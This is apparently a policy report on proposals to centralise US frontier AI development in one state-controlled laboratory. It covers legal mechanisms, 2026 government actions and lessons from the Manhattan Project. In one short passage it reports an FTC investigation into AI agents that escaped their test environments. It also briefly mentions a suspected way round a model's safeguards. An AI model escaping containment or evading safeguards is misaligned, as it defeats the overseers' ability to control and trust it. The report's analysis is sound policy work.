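# A single state-run laboratory for frontier AI: how to judge the case for and against

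## What it would mean to put frontier AI in one state-run laboratory

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States, private companies build these systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, researchers, officials and journalists have argued that the government should take over this work, or predicted that it will. In the most far-reaching version, a single state-controlled laboratory would do all of the country's frontier AI development. Most of the debate concerns the United States, with China as the rival, though the Chinese government could make the same choice.

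### What a frontier developer owns, and why there are so few

A frontier model begins as a network of adjustable numbers. Computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through it and gradually correct the numbers until the model predicts that data well. Later rounds of training reward useful answers and finished tasks. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in files. Anyone who copies those files has the model without paying to train it, which is why theft is so prominent in the arguments for state control.

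Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, linked together in data centres and running for weeks or months. The same sort of chip then runs the finished model for its users. Few organisations can pay for this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts five companies that control the models on which other products depend, and attributes the small number to the cost of data and hardware. The expense also recurs. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders point out that a model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears. They add that Chinese developers, and others who give their models away, are only a few months behind.

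To create a single laboratory, the government would have to deal with a handful of firms and their chips, which is manageable. But the laboratory would have a monopoly only on frontier AI, and only within the country. Anyone could still download a model close to the best available a few months earlier, unless the government suppressed those models too.

### How many developers, and who controls them

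Arguments about nationalising AI often treat two questions as one: how many organisations in a country develop frontier AI, and whether private owners or the state have the final say over them. Centralisation means cutting the number of organisations to one. Nationalisation means that the state takes ownership of an AI company, or control over its main decisions. Either can happen without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

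In the United States, *several private developers* now build frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whom it described as bitter rivals, had each published a detailed plea for regulation within five weeks. In the same weeks, the US government intervened twice to restrict or delay access to frontier models. The state can therefore intervene in companies it does not own. If it controls particular decisions, such as release or access, while the company stays private, the arrangement is soft nationalisation.

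*One private developer.* In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that companies would rush towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all mental work. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If every company had made and kept this promise, the field would have shrunk to one developer without help from the state. The promise is missing from the principles that OpenAI published in April 2026, as Euronews (2026) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, now wants to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring".

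*Several state-controlled developers.* Schneier and Sanders would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into government agencies. They would split each company in two, running its research like a national laboratory and its data centres like local water or electricity utilities. They expect that some private laboratories might survive, which would leave a mix of state and private developers. They also mention public AI laboratories in Switzerland, Spain and Singapore, none of which required the state to close other developers.

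This report judges an arrangement in which a single state-controlled laboratory does all of a country's frontier AI work. Creating it takes two separate acts. The state must gain control of a developer, and it must stop everyone else in the country from working at the frontier, by merger or by prohibition. A government that founds its own laboratory but leaves companies free to do frontier work has only added a competitor.

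Several states could also share control of the laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership of companies and allied governments under American leadership, arguing that a private firm has little legitimacy when it takes decisions that could affect all of humanity. The partnership would guard its secrets better than a company but less well than a single nation. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* goes further and tentatively ranks an international project above the other feasible ways of governing AGI. These variants change who governs the laboratory, but they don't solve the problem of having a sole developer.

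### From a forecast to a recommendation

The proposal in its current form dates from June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, he forecast that around 2026 or 2027, frightening demonstrations of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories would alarm the US government. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies have not merged, but more than a year remains in the period he named.

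Aschenbrenner acknowledged that this need not be literal nationalisation. He compared it to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between the government, the AI companies and the owners of the big data centres. The comparison is awkward because Boeing and Lockheed Martin are competing contractors, whereas the merger would make his Project a single laboratory.

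Some of his reasons concern who should be in charge. He thinks no private company could withstand full-strength Chinese espionage without the intelligence agencies. He also thinks a chief executive should not command something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction, when courts, Congress and military norms already exist to restrain that kind of command. His other reasons concern the number of developers. He argues that rival companies would pressure one another to rush through the most dangerous period, just when the West might want to "spend some of our lead" on safety problems, and that a merged effort could use every available chip. He presents all these reasons as one case, but a reader persuaded by his points about espionage and command could still prefer three closely guarded companies under government contract.

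He described his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the state will step in whether or not anyone likes it. Even if he is right, that is no evidence that the state should step in, and he said he was not confident that a government project would be competent. But he thought every alternative was worse, and that regulation would move too slowly in a year when the situation changed every week.

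Five months later the idea reached Congress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to report on the security side of trade with China, made it the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The report, which all twelve members approved, asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and ..." AGI. The specific measures fall short of the single secret state laboratory that the name of the wartime atomic bomb programme suggests. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with "leading" AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would fund them. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a priority rating, so that the project's orders came before others. Neither measure merges the companies or takes control of them, so a government could carry out both and still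 have several private developers, which would have more money and work faster.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made the first detailed comparison of one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note that appeared two weeks after the Commission's report. They complained that nobody had analysed the question in enough detail, given its importance, and they called their own work rough. They asked how reducing the number of Western projects to one would affect racing, the security of the weights, and the concentration of power, and concluded, with much doubt, that centralising would be a mistake. They also rejected the view that a single project is inevitable, so it is still worth judging whether to have one.

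Researchers at Forethought link the number of AGI developers to the question of control. They expect AGI projects to work closely with the government however many there are. But a government has limited attention, and there is only one President, so if there are fewer projects, each can work more closely with the centre of the state. The projects and the government would then be less independent of each other. A merger that began as purely private would therefore probably not stay that way.

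### Who wants what in 2026

By 2026 the subject had spread beyond the small circle of people who study AI risk. Altman raised it himself in a public question session on X, after a disputed contract with the Pentagon (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). He said he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes the remark along with his caveat that this did not seem very likely on the current course. He was musing and offered no plan, but the remark fits what else he said in that session. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he was "terrified" of AI companies that act as if they had more power than the government.

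On the American left the case is about ownership. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the public should own AI because the companies built it out of humanity's collective work, and that any bailout of the industry should take the form of nationalisation. Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if their value on financial markets falls to very little. The journalist Spencer Ackerman attaches no such condition, arguing in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that a few oligarchs cannot be left holding a weapon of mass destruction. After readers took this for a bailout, he replied three days later in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he would pay the owners nothing, and called the matter "a sovereignty question".

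Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects all these forms of state control, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the government own half of each large AI company. In June 2026 he argued that state control, whether through outright ownership or shareholdings, would replace competition with political favour, weaken the United States against its rivals and give officials influence over what people can read and say. He calls the shareholdings "soft" nationalisation, using the term more broadly than for control over particular decisions. His argument about speech applies to any state control, but his argument about competition is strongest against a single laboratory, because it would have no domestic rivals.

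Sorted by number, control and purpose, the main positions look like this:

| Position | Developers | Control | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | One, by merger | Government, perhaps through a joint venture | Security, safety and a lead over China |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Several | Companies under government contract | American leadership in AGI |
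| Schneier and Sanders | Two public agencies, perhaps some private firms | Agencies under Congress | Public benefit |
| Ackerman | The existing companies | The state, without compensation | Taking power from the owners |
| Thierer, R Street Institute | Several | Private | Innovation and free speech |

Of the proposals in the table, only Aschenbrenner's describes a single laboratory. The others who want more state involvement would accept something short of that, and they could not easily share one laboratory because their purposes call for different designs. A laboratory meant to beat China would train its next model as soon as it could, while one meant for safety must be willing to wait. Aschenbrenner hopes for both, but that depends on having a lead large enough to allow some delay. Schneier and Sanders regard AGI as a fanciful and antisocial goal, whereas the Commission wants it above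 all. Schneier and Sanders also want open and transparent models, while Aschenbrenner would have researchers vetted, monitored and confined to a secure facility, and a laboratory cannot both publish its weights and keep them secret.

Security is the purpose national-security writers agree on most. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how the government might set up and protect such a project, asserts that every American frontier laboratory is "almost certainly" penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a more guarded finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the American military, that it may be impossible to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without government help. This is a reason for government help, but whether that help requires merging the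 laboratories is a separate question, and the two are easily confused.

Someone who has to judge the proposal therefore needs answers to nine questions:

1. By what legal means could a government take control, and how far have governments already gone?
2. What do the atomic bomb project and other state programmes show about laboratories of this kind?
3. Would a single laboratory end the race between companies, in which developers cut safety work or delay so that nobody overtakes them?
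4. What would it do to the same race between states, and to the lead, meaning the time that China would need to reach present American capability?
5. Would it prevent theft of the weights, and misuse, in which people (officials among them) do serious harm with AI?
6. Would it make a coup more likely, an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group, whether from outside the government or under its own leader?
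7. Could citizens lose their practical means of influencing the state even if no coup took place?
8. Which limits could Congress, the courts or others put on the laboratory, and would those limits hold once it was powerful?
9. Could regulated private companies, or some other arrangement, secure the same benefits at less risk?

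## How a government could take control, and how far governments have gone

A government can gain some control over frontier AI without taking over a company. The Cairo Review's June 2026 analysis *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a likely American path in stages, with seizure as a last resort. Each stage moves different decisions from the company to the state.

### Four degrees of control

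The first form of control is *visibility*, where companies must tell the state about their test results, security, accidents and the size of their computing clusters. They still decide what to train and what to sell.

Under *conditional permission*, officials can delay a model's release, limit it to vetted users, or forbid the company to publish the weights. In a strict version, the company also needs approval before a large training run. The company still controls its staff, budget and research plans.

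*Operational integration* involves the state in the companies' daily work. Companies build classified versions of their models, keep some of them in secure facilities, and let officials decide how much computing power goes to government tasks. In return they get priority access to chips and electricity. They also come to depend on defence contracts. All of this is still soft nationalisation unless officials end up making the companies' main decisions.

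The last degree of control is *seizure*, in which the state takes the company or its assets. It then makes every remaining decision, including whom to employ, when to train the next model, and whether to stop. Merging the laboratories into one would still be a separate step.

### What American law allows

The obvious tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the President make a company accept a government contract and fill it ahead of other orders. He can also offer loans, subsidies and purchase commitments to expand the supply of things the military needs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), to use priority orders the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without causing real hardship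 in the civilian market.

These powers suit chips and data centres better than laboratories. A priority order requires a company to fill the government's order first, but it does not give officials the company's model weights or a say in its next training run. The original Act let the President requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953.

The Act is also close to expiring. Most of its powers end on a fixed date unless Congress renews them, and lately Congress has renewed them for a few months at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records an extension from January to September 30, 2026. A stopgap spending measure then moved the date to December 11, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The President signed it in early September, according to GovConWire's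 *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The powers were evidently still in force after September, because in late October Trump announced he would use the Act to spend $150 million on fuel production, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

If Congress misses the December date, agencies will be unable to issue new priority contracts, though they could arguably still place orders under some old ones. The law firm Haynes Boone reached that conclusion about a lapse in 2025. A few sections never expire, including one that lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. Rival laboratories that wanted to pool some of their work could find that section more useful than the priority powers.

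A bill in the House would renew the Act for five years but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no matching bill by mid-August. The new limit is weaker than it looks because the President can declare a national emergency.

A government could also try to create a monopoly by buying or reserving so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Priority orders would help by requiring chipmakers and cloud companies to serve the state first, leaving private developers with the rest. But the industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres, and the government would have to buy or reserve more computing power every year as factories made more chips. Google designs its own chips and owns its data centres, so orders for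 new supply would not affect the machines it already has. Computers abroad would be even harder to control. And if the real purpose was to deprive competitors of computing power, officials would struggle to show that they were meeting a military need.

To buy shares, a government needs money and a willing seller, and the control it gains depends on the rights attached to them. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the US government obtained a "golden share" with a veto over certain decisions, including some plant closures. A golden share in an AI company, with a veto over releases or training runs, would give the state more control than a tenth of the ordinary shares.

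A President cannot count on taking over an industry by order alone. In April 1952, when steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, Harry Truman told his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled against him, 6–3, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in labour disputes, and the Court held that the President could not assume that power himself. Judges still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. The President's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's authority and weakest when he acts against its will. When Congress has been silent, his power falls between the two, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight".

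The President's legal authority to order the seizure of Anthropic or OpenAI would be uncertain at best. A 1948 law still lets the President take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders for "articles or materials". It is doubtful that a language model counts as either, and the law was meant to get orders filled, not to merge an industry.

*Youngstown* may protect an AI company less well than it protected the steelmakers, who got their mills back when the Court ruled, almost eight weeks after the seizure. Officials who seized an AI laboratory could copy the model weights on the first day, and no judge could later be sure that every copy had been returned.

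An act of Congress is the only route that clearly leads to a single laboratory. Congress could found the laboratory, fund it, and ban everyone else from training models above a certain size. The Cairo Review mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for AI far beyond human ability, and describes it as an early sign of contingency planning.

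### What compensation might cost

Congress would still have to obey the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually start from market value. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the Associated Press put its value at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). At that price, Anthropic alone would cost about a quarter of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spends each year.

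The figure changes with the share price. Fortune reported in December that Anthropic's shares stood about 45% above the offer price by December 4, compared with 17% after the first day. That implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $850 billion, so buying both companies would cost about $3 trillion, more than two-fifths of annual spending. Google DeepMind has no share price because it belongs to Google's parent company. The Pentagon has asked for about $30 billion in Defense Production Act money for fiscal year 2027, which would buy less than 2% of Anthropic.

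These sums are large but not prohibitive, because the government could borrow the money and would own a business with revenue. If it took a company temporarily, it would owe something closer to rent. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so the government would also have to pay if it copied the weights and left the company in place. Nobody knows how a court would price a copy when the owner keeps the original.

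Closing a competitor could cost the government far less than buying it. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas shut down breweries under a prohibition law without paying their owners. Courts today examine the owner's loss more closely, but a company that could still sell its older models would struggle to show that the state had taken everything. The cheapest way to create a single laboratory is therefore to buy one developer and ban frontier work at the others. Being chosen would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to that developer's shareholders.

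Compensation also matters for the proposals from the left. Schneier and Sanders would wait until the companies had lost most of their market value, when compensation would be small. Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would need a constitutional amendment, or judges willing to abandon a very long line of precedent.

### What Washington has done

The US government has used few of these powers on AI developers. In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers to report safety tests and large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025, so federal officials now see largely what the companies agree to show them.

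In November 2025 Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an executive order that compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It directed the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform and to train AI models for research, but it left companies independent and free to compete.

The fiercest dispute has been over terms of sale. Anthropic let the armed forces and intelligence agencies use its model, Claude, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion, Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to agree, and it refused on February 26.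 On March 3 he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and on March 6 his department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco threw out one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with the company, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work, as Huamani explained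 in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude to stop it from doing authorised work.

Anthropic has asked the appeals court to reconsider its ruling. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon. As of November 20, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Writing that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

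So far the Pentagon has won the right to stop buying from Anthropic, and Anthropic has kept both prohibitions. Nobody has forced the company to supply a model for uses it forbids. Still, Anthropic puts its lost business in the billions of dollars, and a smaller company might well have given in. Not all of the government shunned Anthropic. The Cairo Review cites reports from June that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the general public because the model was so good at hacking.

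In June, Trump signed an order that sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models before launch, for 30 days and under confidentiality protections. The order does not require a licence. But the Cairo Review reports that some AI executives came to believe officials expected early access and constant consultation.

The same month, the government temporarily restricted access to Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos. Officials believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards, but they gave no evidence. Press reports traced the warning to Amazon Web Services, the cloud company, and Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. This was conditional permission in practice, but it was never clear who had the authority to refuse it, and there was no settled procedure for what evidence a refusal required or how the company could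 appeal.

Ownership also came up in June, when Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss giving Americans an equity stake. Stan notes that Trump had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but that the legal mechanism for this one was unclear. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a report that Sam Altman had suggested that each leading company give a 5% stake to American sovereign funds. After Anthropic's first day of trading, 5% of the company would have been worth about $88 billion, and Sanders's proposed half about $875 billion. A passive 5% stake might benefit citizens, but it would not transfer any decisions to the state.

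On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Superintelligence" ordinarily means AI far more capable than any human, but the administration uses the phrase for all AI, including simple chatbots, so the accord's name is not evidence of a secret programme to build superhuman AI.

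The Accord is one page long and has no penalties or timeline, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but declined to sign. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

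The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced in early October, answers to him and his chief of staff. Its four leaders are the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's technology chief, the government's personnel director and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The vice president and the treasury secretary are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force has no budget or legal authority, but its members have considerable authority through their own offices. The FTC, for example, is already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Companies will take the members' authority into account when deciding how to respond to a nonbinding request from the Force.

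Few of these measures bind the companies:

| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Binds federal agencies only |
| Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, March 2026 | One designation stands and governs defence work; a court struck down the other |
| Order on pre-release access, June 2026 | Voluntary for companies |
| Restriction of Fable 5, June 2026 | Took effect for a time; authority unclear |
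| Public stakes, June and July 2026 | Proposals |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary, without penalties |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No legal powers of its own |

### How China steers without owning

The Chinese government has much more power over its companies, so it has less need to take them over. Developers must register their models with the authorities. Officials can also use cybersecurity reviews, data rules, party channels inside companies and administrative instructions. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering".

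Much of the state's influence over laboratories comes from its role as a supplier and customer. State-owned enterprises are building large computing platforms, and their supervisory body has pressed them to build more, so a laboratory that needs chips or big customers has good reason to follow official priorities. The current five-year plan adds model evaluation, national monitoring of computing capacity, and state purchases of computing services. Officials can use any of these to redirect a laboratory without buying a share in it.

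The Chinese government has reasons not to go further. China's leading laboratories depend on engineers who could work elsewhere, on open research and on paying customers. If a takeover drove away the best researchers or required several approvals for every experiment, the laboratory could fall behind even with privileged access to chips. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry, whereas American agencies already use private companies' models for intelligence work.

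### What could bring the next step

The United States has visibility, mostly by consent, and has tried conditional permission once, over Fable 5, without settled rules. It has also begun operational integration in places. Anthropic engineers, for example, have worked inside the National Security Agency, but no American official runs a private laboratory's research. China routinely uses both visibility and conditional permission, and its control over computing power gives it some operational integration. Neither government has seized any leading laboratories or begun to merge them.

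The Cairo Review names four things that could lead Washington to take control: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a leap that officials discover too late, military dependence on private models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. The first has partly happened with Mythos. Most would justify control over particular decisions more easily than a merger. Officials who learned of a training run too late would want compulsory reporting, and a military that relied on Claude would want guaranteed supply. A Chinese breakthrough is the most likely to lead to calls for one national effort, because a government that feared losing might want all its chips and researchers in one place.

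Events that could lead Beijing to take control include a laboratory becoming indispensable and resisting guidance, a serious safety or political incident, a war or acute crisis over Taiwan, and a loss of control over computing power if companies moved their training abroad. The Cairo Review gives most weight to evidence that an American laboratory had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still relied on companies whose incentives differed from the state's. Even then, it expects Beijing to start with tighter licences, compulsory access and direct orders, and to formally nationalise a company only if those measures failed.

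## What the atomic bomb project and other precedents show

There is no merged AI laboratory to study, so people who argue about the proposal turn to older cases, usually the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The U.S.-China Commission and the Genesis Mission order both invoked it, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). The project's speed and success explain its appeal, but it was not a single government laboratory.

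### One customer and many contractors

President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale production in December 1942, and American aircraft dropped the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The official history, Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010), puts the cost at about $2.2 billion and the peak workforce at about 130,000. Workers kept leaving the big production sites, so the contractors had to hire some 600,000 people in all.

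In its most expensive year, the atomic bomb project cost about 0.4% of American output. The same share today would be roughly $125 billion, less than the AI industry already spends on data centres in a year. In 1942 only the government would have paid for an atomic bomb, but private investors are already paying for frontier AI. A state-run laboratory therefore needs a justification other than funding, at least until costs reach the trillions of dollars that Aschenbrenner expects.

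Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on making the explosive material for the bombs. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.89 billion of spending to the end of 1945. More than four-fifths of it went to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, where plants produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bombs, received 4%.

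Companies did most of this work. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge and Tennessee Eastman operated it. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford, after General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in command, appealed to its managers' patriotism. Even Los Alamos operated under a contract with the University of California. Such contracts were normal in wartime. The federal science office that directed the atomic work until 1942 preferred contracting with universities and companies to running its own laboratories, according to *A New Endless Frontier* (2026) by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. The Manhattan Project had one customer, one commander and many private suppliers, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's joint venture than to an agency that employs every researcher directly.

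Groves also pursued two ways of enriching uranium and a third route through plutonium at the same time, so that the project did not depend on one method. He later added another enrichment plant. A single AI laboratory could likewise fund rival teams, but its director would have to insist on it, because chips in use for one team's training run are unavailable to the others.

The project had no domestic competitor, but fear of Germany was enough to make it hasty. Groves skipped the pilot plants that normally come between the laboratory and the factory, and Gosling describes the result as "endless troubleshooting". The physicist Arthur Compton built the first reactor at a sports ground in the middle of Chicago without telling Groves or the supervising committee. When they found out, they took several days to satisfy themselves that a runaway reaction was unlikely.

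### What Congress knew

Groves could ignore most political considerations because few politicians knew what he was doing. At first officials paid for the work with money that Congress had voted for army engineering and other purposes. In 1944 they needed another $800 million, and congressional leaders hid it in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". The reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight legislators knew what the money was for.

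Other members of Congress noticed that a very large project was under way. In February 1945 the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson (1945), reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*. The War Department had already stopped Senator Harry Truman's committee on war spending from visiting Hanford, and Albert Engel, a Republican congressman, was now threatening an investigation. Patterson proposed to show Engel roughly how much the project had spent on land, roads and housing, and thought this would satisfy him "for the time being". Truman learned what the project was for only after he became president that April.

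A government could hardly hide the cost of a national AI laboratory in the same way, since data centres and their power lines are conspicuous. But Engel knew about the roads and housing and still could not find out what they were for. A member of Congress who drives past a data centre today likewise cannot tell which model is running inside, or on whose orders.

### The rival that dropped out

The scientists who first pressed for the bomb feared that Germany would build one. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, traces how that fear lasted after its cause was gone. The fear peaked in mid-1942, when Compton warned that German bombs might fall in 1943. At about the same time, German officials were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort to deserve high priority.

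By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no serious progress. Groves replied that he could not accept this while there was any definite possibility of a German bomb. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told congressional leaders that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November the scientific head of the Allied mission that searched captured German laboratories reported that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos for this reason.

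The war with Japan gave the others a reason to stay. But the project had begun as a deterrent against a German bomb and had become a way to attack a country that had no bomb. Most of the few people who knew enough to debate this change were working on the project. A laboratory founded to beat China could face the same problem. Its leaders and the intelligence agencies would hold the evidence about how close China was, and some doubt would nearly always remain to justify carrying on.

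### What the spies took

Groves's security officers read letters, listened to telephone calls and opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). They caught no spy at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015).

At least three people at the Los Alamos laboratory passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, arrived with the British team in 1944 and gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in January 1950. Theodore Hall, the laboratory's youngest scientist, was 19 when he decided to pass on secrets. According to the journalist Sarah Pruitt, the public learned of his spying only in the mid-1990s, when the US government released decrypted Soviet messages. Prosecutors never charged him.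 The third spy was David Greenglass, a machinist. In 2019 historians named a fourth, Oscar Seborer.

The leaks had begun before Los Alamos existed. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London sent Moscow the British report that first showed a bomb was feasible, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Both this leak and Fuchs's came through Britain, an ally of the United States, which makes them relevant to proposals for a laboratory shared among several states.

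Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme run from six months to about three years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Georgy Flerov, a physicist in the programme, thought the spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most", according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Holloway's history of the programme, which Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) summarises, suggests that without stolen information the first Soviet bomb would have come in 1951 or 1952 instead of August 1949. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can work out a number, because Soviet scientists repeated all the work themselves.

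The American lead lasted four years, from the first American test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one. If these estimates are about right, it would have lasted between four and a half and seven years without the spies, so they shortened it by about a tenth to two-fifths. They could not shorten it further because the Soviet Union still needed plutonium to use the design. According to Holloway, the Soviet programme copied the American bomb but had to shut down its first production reactor for a year, and got no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

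Secrecy also did not give American officials a reliable idea of how long their lead would last. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the atomic work, predicted that it would last three or four years at most. The historian Houghton writes that by 1949 the consensus in Washington was that the Soviet Union would probably not have a bomb before 1953.

The atomic bomb project was a single project with military guards and a wartime budget, yet it failed to keep its central design from a determined state. We can't know whether several competing projects would have leaked more. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's conclusion that if AI secrets leaked at a similar rate, rivals would stay close behind, and a laboratory that had put off its safety research until the final stage would have very little time to do it.

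### The state monopoly and its end

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control atomic energy. The first bill, which Groves supported, would have given military officers a strong position on the governing commission. Many of the project's scientists objected, and Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put five civilians, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge. Under the act, the government owned all material that could be used to make a bomb and the plants that produced it. Information about nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and a person who passed it on in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

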